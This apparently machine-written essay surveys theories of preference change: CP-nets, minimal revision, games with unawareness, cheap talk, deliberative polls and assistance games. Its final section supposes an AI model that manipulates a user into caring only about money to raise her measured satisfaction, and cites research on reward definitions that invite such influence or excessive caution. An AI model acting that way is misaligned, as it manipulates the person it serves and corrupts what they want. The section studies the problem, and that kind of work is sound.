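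Two of the repairs are equally small. When repairs tie, Cadilhac and colleagues keep only what the smallest ones have in common. These two share only the new preference for Chinese over Afghan, so the person loses both older preferences and has no view on the Bangladeshi restaurant. This also readmits the third ranking, which reverses every pair. Haret and Wallner prove that the problem arises for any measure of distance that meets four natural conditions, if the result has to be a single list of preferences. Such a list can't represent that the Bangladeshi restaurant belongs either first or last.

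Sven Ove Hansson's 1995 theory of preference change can express this. It represents a person's preferences by a set of rankings, and a statement about them holds if it is true in every ranking. Hansson can also break the tie by asking which options the person is reconsidering and keeping the order of the others the same where possible. If the Chinese food was better than the person remembered, they keep Afghan over Bangladeshi and move Chinese to the top. If the Afghan food was a disappointment, they keep Bangladeshi over Chinese and move Afghan to the bottom.

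Hansson's theory also covers people who drop a preference without forming a new one, and people who start or stop considering an option. But it doesn't connect preferences with beliefs, and it ranks only complete alternatives, so it has no counterpart to the conditional statements in a CP-net.

Ties for the smallest revision become more common as the number of options grows. Alechina, Liu and Logan, in *Efficient minimal preference change*, describe someone who ranks apples first, then pears, oranges and bananas. She learns that bananas are much healthier than apples and comes to prefer them. The smallest revision reverses three pairs, and there are three ways to do it. She can move bananas to the top, move apples to the bottom, or rank the fruit as pears, bananas, apples, oranges. The paper gives a fast method for finding a smallest set of rankings to withdraw when one preference must be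 given up. It also proves that the problem is NP-hard when several must be given up at once, so no known method stays fast as the number of preferences grows.

A theory that revises utilities has the same difficulty. According to Grüne-Yanoff, Richard Bradley's Bayesian theory allows all three new rankings of the restaurants. Grüne-Yanoff considers adding a rule to change the utilities of as few options as possible. That rule would exclude the third ranking but leave the other two, since the person could either raise the utility of the Chinese restaurant or lower that of the Afghan one.

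Grüne-Yanoff gives several reasons for changing preferences as little as possible. It takes effort to work out a revision and more effort to live by it, especially when it goes against an appetite. A preference may also be all that remains of good reasoning the person has forgotten. And people could hardly make long-term plans if their preferences changed more than necessary.

These are good reasons to keep a preference that the new information doesn't affect. But counting pairs treats each preference as if it rested on its own separate reason. If the woman in the fruit example used to choose by taste and now chooses by health, she should also reconsider pears and oranges. The smallest repair would leave her ranking some fruit by health and the rest by taste.

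### Which preferences go first?

When two repairs change the same number of preferences, Cadilhac and colleagues break the tie using how preferences depend on one another. A preference that depends on nothing else has a surrender value of 0. Any other preference has a value one higher than the highest value among those it directly depends on. The person gives up the preference with the higher value.

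Suppose a traveller prefers day flights to night flights, but wants a stop by day and a nonstop flight at night. They then say they would rather take a nonstop night flight than a day flight with a stop. Their old preferences for day flights and for stops by day together imply the opposite, so they must give up one of them. The preference for stops depends on the time of travel and has a value of 1, while the preference for day flights has a value of 0, so the traveller gives up the preference for stops by day.

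This protects the more basic preference, which seems sensible. However, the surrender value measures the length of a chain of dependence, not the number of factors involved. A preference that depends on five separate conditions has a value of 1, while one at the end of a chain of two has a value of 2. The rule also can't break the tie between the restaurants, because all the conflicting rankings concern the same variable. For the same reason, it doesn't decide any of the conflicts in Cadilhac and colleagues' examples.

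The principle of smallest change is enough for the diner's case. Suppose she also prefers coffee to tea. If she discovers chocolate and likes it, she adds that preference and keeps the others. If she discovers wine and wants white with fish and red with soup, the new preference depends on her meal, but her preference about the meal doesn't change. Discovering turmeric changes more, because her preference about the meal comes to depend on it.

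| | Preference about the meal |
|---|---|
| Before she discovers turmeric | Fish over soup |
| Afterwards, with turmeric | Soup over fish |
| Afterwards, without turmeric | Fish over soup |

She still prefers fish when there is no turmeric, because nothing she has learned conflicts with that preference. If she preferred soup in that case too, the change would have nothing to do with turmeric.

The rest of the net doesn't quite fit the story, though. Cadilhac and colleagues record that she always prefers having turmeric, but in the story she likes it only with soup. If we record that instead, her preference about turmeric depends on the meal and her preference about the meal depends on turmeric. The net then can't rank soup with turmeric above plain fish, which was the main thing she learned, because that ranking requires a series of improvements that each change one thing. The first change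 would give her either fish with turmeric or plain soup, and she likes both less than plain fish.

### Full car parks

Some preferences only serve a goal, and Cadilhac and colleagues have a separate rule for revising these when beliefs change. Suppose you want to go shopping and prefer the car to the bus, but then hear that the car parks are full. You choose utilities that fit your preferences. Then, for each means of transport, you multiply the utility of going shopping that way by the probability that you will manage to do so. If the bus makes shopping more likely and now scores higher than the car, you normally replace "car over bus" with "bus over car".

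The trouble is that many different utilities fit the same preference. Suppose the probabilities are 30 per cent for the car and 90 per cent for the bus.

| Utility of shopping by car | Utility of shopping by bus | Score for car | Score for bus | New preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | Bus |
| 10 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.8 | Car |
| 20 | 12 | 6.0 | 10.8 | Bus |

Cadilhac and colleagues are aware of this and allow people to choose utilities that make a revision unnecessary. But then the rule can't predict whether someone will revise. The last row shows another problem. It adds 10 to both utilities in the row above, which should make no difference to a choice between gambles, but does here because the rule leaves out the utility of not getting to the shops.

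The rule also gives the wrong result when the car parks have space again. Your recorded preference is now for the bus, so any utilities that fit it must be at least as high for the bus as for the car. If both are equally likely to get you to the shops, you will have no reason to switch back. Someone who maximises expected utility would return to the car, because the full car parks changed only their beliefs.

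The theory already has a better way to handle such cases. Cadilhac and colleagues follow Asher and Lascarides in discarding outcomes a person believes won't happen, so you can take the bus today and still prefer the car.

### Why should the new preference win?

Under Cadilhac and colleagues' rules, the revised preferences always include the new preference, unless it contradicts itself. This is reasonable for the diner, who has tasted the soup, but less so for someone who has just let a hawker talk them into wanting an ornament.

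Haret and Wallner also assume that the new preference must be accepted. In their example, a streaming service has guessed a user's taste in films, and the user corrects the guess. The service should accept the correction, since the user knows better. But people revising their own preferences may have good reason to distrust a new preference, and neither theory lets them reject it.

The rules also don't predict which new preferences people will form. When the smoker comes to dislike cigarettes, for example, the modeller adds the dislike and the rules determine what else must change. Cadilhac and colleagues similarly distinguish Spohn's holiday example from his hawkers example by including a preference for waiting in one and a preference for not listening in the other.

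Games need more than a rule for revising preferences, because players have to anticipate each other. Cadilhac and colleagues describe what a player will aim for given their current preferences and beliefs, but they don't define an equilibrium for players who revise their preferences during the game. They also leave methods for calculating the new best strategies to future work. Suppose Ben has to decide where to go before Ana chooses her hours, and in the meantime she may discover a third way to spend her day. Her present preferences don't settle what she would do then, and Ben can't assign probabilities to discoveries he hasn't thought of.

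### Games with unawareness

Game theorists have approached the problem by studying unawareness, which means not having a possibility in mind at all, rather than being unsure whether it holds. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) describes a game with several trees instead of one. One tree contains all the available moves, and smaller trees leave some out. A player reasons within one tree at a time and may switch to a larger one after a surprise. Players can also consider which tree another player has in mind.

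In one of their examples, two friends are choosing a concert. Row's payoff comes first.

| | Col hears Bach | Col hears Stravinsky | Col hears Mozart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row hears Bach | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Row hears Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Row hears Mozart | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

Mozart is best for Col whatever Row does, so if Col can go to all three concerts, both friends hear Mozart and Row gets 2.

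Suppose first that the Mozart concert is in a distant town, and Col can get there only if Row lends Col a car. If Row keeps the car, Col can work out that Row has given up a payoff of 2 and must be hoping for the 3 from Bach. Col therefore goes to hear Bach, and Row gets 3.

Now suppose the Mozart concert is in town, but Col doesn't know it exists. If Row doesn't mention it, Col again can't go, but this time doesn't know that Row has given anything up. Col therefore has no particular reason to expect Row at the Bach concert, and they may go to different concerts. So we can't model Col's unawareness just by deleting the Mozart concert from the game.

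Heifetz and colleagues also show that being unaware of a possibility differs from giving it a probability of zero. In another example, an expert who faces a heavy penalty for false advice recommends one of two policies. The decision-maker is certain that the first policy is right, but the expert recommends the second. A decision-maker who had considered the situation in which the second is right, and given it a probability of zero, can now conclude that it must have arisen, because nothing else would explain the advice. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, which doesn't determine what to believe after an event that had a probability of zero.

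A decision-maker who had never thought of that situation can't reach this conclusion and may decide that the expert is irrational. Heifetz and colleagues add that a surprised person may invent a false explanation, for example that the expert's interests conflict with theirs.

In these games, an outcome has the same payoffs in every tree that contains it, so discovering new outcomes never changes how a player ranks the old ones. This assumption fits the diner if we describe her original soup as soup without turmeric. It wouldn't fit if turmeric put her off fish enough to make her prefer even plain soup to fish.

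The modeller also has to include everything the players might discover. An economist explaining a past negotiation can often do this, but a player in the middle of Settlers of Catan can't. Cadilhac and colleagues' approach works better here because a player can add an option to a CP-net when someone proposes it.

Heifetz and colleagues ask which strategies players in these games could reasonably choose if they try to explain each other's earlier moves as rational. They don't use equilibrium because players usually reach one by learning from experience or by agreeing on it beforehand, and neither prepares them for a surprise.

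### What players discover by playing

Other theorists have defined equilibria for games with unawareness. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, objects that players may be unable to repeat these equilibria. In one example, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it to an employee. She knows of two things the employee might do, and she would rather delegate in either case. But the employee's best choice is a third option she is unaware of, which gives him a payoff of 10 and her nothing. She delegates, gets nothing and discovers the third option, so next time she does the job herself.

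Existing definitions all select the strategies from the first round, in which she delegates. Schipper argues that this can't be an equilibrium in the usual sense of something players settle into, because she would delegate only once. Standard accounts of how players reach equilibrium cover only learning, in which people rule out possibilities, and not discovery, in which they add new ones.

Schipper therefore follows the players from round to round, adding what they discover in one round to the game they play in the next. In finite games, players who choose rationalizable strategies can reach a game in which they make no more discoveries. That game has a self-confirming equilibrium, in which players do the best they can given their beliefs and observe nothing that contradicts them. Two players may still, for example, each be unaware of an action that the other could take but never does.

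The players in this theory think only about the current round, so the employee never holds back his third option to keep the manager delegating, although a patient employee might. Schipper also doesn't model how the players' behaviour settles down after the last discovery. The result applies only to finite games, so if players can always invent another offer, it doesn't guarantee that discoveries will end.

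### Discovering that something else matters

People can also realise that they care about something they had overlooked. *Unawareness of decision criteria in multicriteria games* (Sasaki, 2022) studies players who have several goals but may be unaware of some of them. Suppose Ana has thought only about money, so she works a full day and Ben goes to the market. If she then realises that free time matters to her too, she no longer has a reason to prefer the full day, and any of the four outcomes could occur.

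Sasaki proves that if players reject an action only when another is better for every goal, being unaware of some goals can remove actions they could reasonably choose, but never adds any. If players also reject an action when another is better for some goals and equally good for the rest, unawareness can also add actions. For example, someone who thinks only about pay could take either of two equally paid jobs, but would reject the one with longer hours once they also thought about free time.

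A CP-net handles Ana's discovery well. "More money is better" holds other things being equal, so she can add "more free time is better" without withdrawing it. But full/market and half/home now differ in free time as well as money, so the net no longer ranks them, and her previously complete ranking has gaps.

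## Does talk reveal a preference, create one or hide one?

Suppose Ben asks Ana what matters to her before either of them plans the day, and she says she cares far more about money than about free time. She may be reporting a preference she already had. She may never have weighed the two against each other until Ben asked, and formed the preference while answering. Or she may have chosen her words for their effect on Ben, whatever she wants. The rules that update a CP-net after each utterance would record the same preference in all three cases.

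### Cheap talk

Economists usually assume that speakers know what they want, and ask how much of it they will reveal. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message. The receiver then acts, and both care about the action. Economists call the message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on payoffs and doesn't bind anyone.

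For example, let *t*, a number between 0 and 1, measure how much a job matters to Ana. Ben thinks every value is equally likely. He wants to spend a share *t* of his day helping her, but she wants him to spend *t* + *b*. Each loses the square of the difference between the share Ben spends and the share they want him to spend.

Suppose *b* is 0.1. If Ben believed every number, Ana would add 0.1 to the truth. Ben would expect this and discount what she said, and she would exaggerate further, so exact reports can't be an equilibrium. But she can still credibly say whether the job matters "a little" or "a lot". In equilibrium, she says "a little" if *t* is below 0.3 and "a lot" if it is above. Ben responds with the average of the range she reports, 0.15 or 0.65. At *t* = 0.3 Ana would like 0.4, halfway between the two, so she doesn't mind which message she sends. She prefers 0.15 when *t* is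 lower and 0.65 when it is higher.

Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium divides the range into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the truth. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof, but the theorem stands. The table shows the most informative equilibrium for different values of *b*.

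| Extra help Ana wants (*b*) | Number of messages | Ana's cut-off points | Ben's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.083 |

As their interests diverge, Ana's messages become vaguer, until Ben learns nothing from them. This hurts both of them on average. If they could choose an equilibrium before Ana learned *t*, both would choose the one with the most messages.

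Ana knows *t* exactly throughout. A vague statement is therefore weak evidence that someone's preferences are incomplete, because a person with a complete ranking may have good reason to describe it only roughly.

Cheap talk is a natural model for statements about preferences because such statements are hard to check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. Ben can show Ana his diary to prove that he is busy on Thursday, but he can't show her anything that proves he dislikes Thursdays.

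### Ana's false claim

In the game with the market, Ana can gain by misstating her preferences. If her true weight on money is 1/2, full/market is worth 2.5 to her and half/home is worth 2. Both are equilibria, so Ben couldn't tell which to expect even if he knew her weight.

Ana falsely tells Ben that her weight is above 3/4. Someone with that weight would work a full day whatever Ben did, so if he believes her, he goes to the market. She then gets 2.5 from a full day and 1.5 from a half day, so she works the full day, as he expected, and they reach the equilibrium she prefers.

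Ben loses nothing, since he gets 2 in either equilibrium, and he can't discover the lie from what Ana does that day. Ana didn't need to lie. She could have said, "I'm going to work a full day." If Ben believes this, she will want to do it. If she were planning a half day, she would want him to stay home, so she would have no reason to say it.

If Ben thinks every weight from 0 to 1 is equally likely, he shouldn't take Ana's claim literally. She would rather have him at the market whenever her weight is above 2/5, so she might say it is above 3/4 even when it is only above 2/5. He can conclude only that it is above 2/5, but that is enough, because she will then work a full day if he goes to the market. If she says she cares more about free time, he can stay home and expect her to work a half day. Ben then gets 2 every time, instead of the 1.75 he averaged by always going to the market without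 asking.

If Ben's utilities are swapped, so that he wants to stay home when Ana works a full day and go to the market when she works a half day, there is no equilibrium in which anything she says affects what he does. Suppose some statement made him more likely to go to the market. Ana would make it only if she was planning a full day, because she wants him at home when she works a half day. But Ben would then expect a full day and stay home.

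Now suppose Ana has no weight until Ben asks, and settles on 0.8 while answering. She says the same words, Ben goes to the market and she works a full day. Full/market is now worth 3.4 to her and half/home 1.4. If the conversation had led her to settle on 0.2 instead, she would have preferred half/home, worth 2.6 to her, to full/market, worth 1.6. Before she answered, she ranked neither equilibrium above the other, so she can't have been trying to secure the one she preferred.

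### Do people form preferences by talking?

The best-known evidence that discussion changes preferences comes from deliberative polls. Researchers survey a random sample of citizens and invite them to a weekend of small-group discussions and sessions with experts, then ask the same questions again. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) analysed nine such polls in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. The polls covered thirteen issues in total, and people ranked three to five options on each.

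List and colleagues wanted to know whether discussion brings a group's rankings closer to being single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it in either direction. For example, coal, natural gas and wind power can be placed in that order on a line from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. A person who ranks coal first, gas second and wind last fits this line, but one who ranks coal first, wind second and gas last doesn't, because gas is closer to coal than wind is. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted the same line.

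| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average share before | Average share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, such as how Texas should meet its electricity needs | 7 | 49% | 63% |
| Moderate, such as the goals of Texas electricity policy | 3 | 31% | 42% |
| High, such as whether Australia should become a republic | 3 | 75% | 74% |

Participants' rankings became more orderly, but not because people came to agree. They agreed less about the best option on nine of the thirteen issues, and their favourites became more varied on average.

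The same polls offer weak evidence that some people formed preferences they had lacked. On electricity policy in three of the Texas polls, the counts of first choices cover 67 per cent of participants before the weekend and 97 per cent afterwards. The rest presumably ranked several options equal first or didn't give a usable ranking. On the other ten issues, the share rose only from 93 to 95 per cent. A person who gives no first choice may have no preference, or may not have bothered to answer the question.

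Participants may have copied rankings from politicians they trusted instead of forming their own. To check this on ten of the issues, List and colleagues divided participants into halves by how many factual questions they answered correctly at the end. The share whose rankings fitted a line rose by an average of 15 percentage points among the better-informed half and 5 points among the others. This suggests learning played a part, though people who know more may differ in other ways.

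An experiment within one of the polls, held in New Haven, gives better evidence that discussion itself mattered. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010) reports that half the participants discussed an airport expansion and then the sharing of tax revenue between towns, while the other half did the reverse. Each half's rankings on revenue sharing became more orderly largely or entirely while that half was discussing it. Little changed on the airport, which people had already argued about for years.

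But none of this shows that participants acquired new basic preferences, since learning that coal is dirty would change only a derived preference. The polls measure the combined effect of new beliefs and new tastes. Some changes in individual answers may also be measurement error. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) proposes a statistical method for separating persuasion in small groups from this error.

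The changes may not last, either. For *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues brought 523 American voters to Dallas for a weekend in 2019 and surveyed a control group of 844. Participating Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 20 of 26 proposals that had sharply divided the parties, while the control group hardly changed. Ten months later, participants had largely returned to their earlier positions, and the remaining effect on their policy views appeared to vanish when compared with the control group. But just before the 2020 election, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, against 4 points in the control group.

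This reversal doesn't settle whether the weekend helped people discover what they had wanted all along or form new preferences. We might expect a discovery to last, but they went home to a bitter election campaign, which could have made them forget what they had learned or change their minds again.

People may also only need time to think, with talking adding nothing. In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned several hundred constituents of two US senators to one of three conditions. Some discussed immigration online in groups. Others worked through the same videos and trade-offs alone, using a questionnaire designed to make them weigh the arguments. The rest had access to the information but could skip it. Discussion had almost twice the overall effect of thinking alone. However, this effect combines satisfaction, knowledge,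 emotions and people's own reports of having changed their minds, so it doesn't measure how much their rankings changed.

Questions alone can affect what people say they want. In a 2003 experiment, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet most students valued the keyboard above a less useful trackball, whatever their number. They seemed to know how the products ranked but not how much money each was worth to them, much as Ana knows that more free time is better but not what it is worth. Some later replications found much weaker effects, so the size of the effect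 is uncertain.

Some models of opinion formation treat talk as influence. In the simplest, each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and other people's. If one person keeps an opinion of 0.3 and another starts at 0.6 but gives the first person's opinion a weight of 0.8, the second moves to 0.36, then to 0.312, and gradually approaches 0.3. *A Constraint Opinion Model* (Gadducci, Olarte and Valencia, 2025) extends this to people who share only partial preferences or who limit how far others can influence them. In these models, people's final opinions depend on who listens to whom, and there is no hidden preference for the conversation to reveal.

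### What a speaker is on record as wanting

A speaker's public commitments may not match what they privately want, so Asher and Lascarides distinguish whether a listener should believe a commitment from whether the speaker made it at all. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, whether to believe it depends on how far the speaker's interests overlap with the listener's. Whether the speaker made it depends partly on the wording.

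Bronston's testimony about Swiss bank accounts shows that what a speaker commits himself to can differ from what listeners believe. He said that his company had had an account, which left him room to deny that he had answered the question about himself. If he had said that *only* his company had had one, he would have committed himself to not having had an account, even if nobody believed him. The US Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction, ruling that the prosecutor should have asked a follow-up question.

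Ana can leave herself room in the same way. If she says "We could really use the money," Ben may infer that she will work a full day. But if he goes to the market and she works a half day, she can fairly reply that she never said she would. She couldn't say this so easily if she had told him that money mattered far more to her than free time.

A commitment can be useful even if there is no preference behind it. Kokkala and colleagues objected that Ben has no reason to expect Ana to work a full day if she would be just as willing to work a half day. Her saying that she will go by money today gives him a reason, provided that she keeps her word when she has no preference for breaking it. She can make and keep this commitment without forming an exchange rate between money and free time. Ben would then be right to go to the market, although it would be a mistake to read her statement as a report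 of her preferences.

### What could tell them apart?

Ben can't tell from the day's events whether Ana already had a weight above 3/4, formed one when he asked, or really has a weight of 1/2. In all three cases she could say the same thing and work a full day. To tell the cases apart, an observer has to change the circumstances.

One way is to remove the incentive to mislead. Ana could write her answer down and seal it until after Ben has chosen. Another is to offer her a private trade, such as giving up two units of free time for one unit of money. Anyone with a weight above 3/4 would accept, while someone with a weight of 1/2 would refuse.

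| Observation | Already had a weight above 3/4 | Formed one when Ben asked | True weight is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she tells Ben | Above 3/4 | Above 3/4 | Above 3/4 |
| What she does if he goes to the market | Works a full day | Works a full day | Works a full day |
| What she writes in a sealed answer | Above 3/4 | Depends on how the question leads her to think | 1/2 |
| Whether she accepts the private trade after talking to Ben | Yes | Yes, if the new weight lasts | No |
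| Whether she would have accepted it before | Yes | Could go either way | No |

Sealed answers and private trades are good tests for a false claim. It is much harder to distinguish a preference Ana already had from one she formed when Ben asked, because an observer who asks her beforehand may cause her to form it then. A small-improvement test before the conversation wouldn't settle this either, because Ana might have a weight without knowing it.

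A better test would use many people and vary the conversation at random. Half might start by discussing what they would do with the money, and half what they would do with the free time. If people are discovering weights they already had, both halves should end up with about the same spread of weights, but if they are forming them, the spread may depend on which topic came first. Ariely and his co-authors' experiment has this design, with random digits in place of a conversation. Talking about money might still remind people of real benefits they had overlooked, so researchers would have to give both groups the same information and then wait to see whether the difference lasted.

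### Assistants that learn what people want

The same question arises in research on AI systems meant to do what a person wants without being told everything in advance. In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant share one utility function, but only the person knows it, so the assistant has to learn it from the person's behaviour. The standard version assumes the function stays fixed, so the person's choices and answers can only reveal it.

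Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, recast the assistance game as a signalling game, in which one player sends a message about something only they know. The person's message is a set of choices, such as preferring a refund now to a refund after inspection. The assistant then carries out a proposal, does nothing, or lets the person decide.

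They prove that the person's best message is the honest one, except possibly when the person knows in advance that they will misjudge the final decision. Lying helped Ana with Ben because he was pursuing his own payoff and she wanted to influence where he went, whereas an assistant is pursuing her payoff. If her weight on money is 1/2 but she tells the assistant it is above 3/4, the assistant will choose 4 units of money and no free time, worth 2 to her, over 2 units of money and 3 of free time, worth 2.5.

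This depends on the assistant serving only her. If Ana and Ben shared an assistant that maximised their combined utility, each could gain by exaggerating their preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists such incentives among the problems with building AI systems to satisfy many people's combined preferences.

An assistant in these games often does best to let the person decide. Suppose it thinks a proposal is equally likely to be worth 3 or −2 to Ana, compared with doing nothing. Going ahead is worth 0.5 on average, but letting her decide is worth 1.5 if she always judges correctly, and 1 if she makes a mistake a fifth of the time. But if the assistant is certain that the proposal is worth 3, letting her decide is worth only 2.4, because she wrongly refuses a fifth of the time. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant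 certain of the person's utility never does best by deferring to someone who makes random errors.

Incomplete preferences can look like errors of this kind. Suppose the assistant keeps making Ana choose between (4, 1) and (1, 3), where the first number is money. If she uses whatever weight comes to mind each time, her answers will vary. An assistant that assumes a single utility function will treat the variation as mistakes, and if it is also certain of its estimate, it will stop letting her decide. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually train language models on forced choices between two answers, without letting people say that they can't compare them.

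They propose to let people say when they can't rank two options, and to represent their preferences with several utility functions. If the person makes no errors, no other action is then better for the assistant than deferring. This result is weaker than it sounds, because few actions are better than others when options are incomparable. The model also still treats the functions as fixed and hidden, so it allows for an Ana who can't rank two options, but not for one who forms a ranking because the assistant asked.

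Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, rather than discovering ones they already have. They add that these reasons and values may not share a common scale. They also object to treating preferences as complete, unchanging and independent of context, and suggest CP-nets as one way to represent incomplete preferences. They rely on philosophical argument and existing research, and report no new experiments.

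Satisfying people's preferences is a risky goal for an assistant that can affect what they want. Full/market is worth 4 to someone who cares only about money, while half/home is worth 3 to someone who cares only about free time. An assistant that aims to maximise Ana's satisfaction could therefore have a reason to talk her out of caring about free time. This comparison assumes that Ana's utilities under different preferences share a common scale, which is as doubtful here as it was for choices between future selves, but an assistant that maximises a single number has to assume some scale.

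In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and co-authors compared eight definitions of what such an assistant should aim for, including satisfying the person's initial preferences or their final ones. They found that each one either gave the assistant a reason to influence people in undesirable ways or made it too cautious to be useful.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should instead meet standards for a good assistant that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Such a standard could forbid it to push Ana towards money, even if she would be glad afterwards. But the negotiators would have to say what they want from an assistant, and they too might be reporting a preference, forming one or bargaining.
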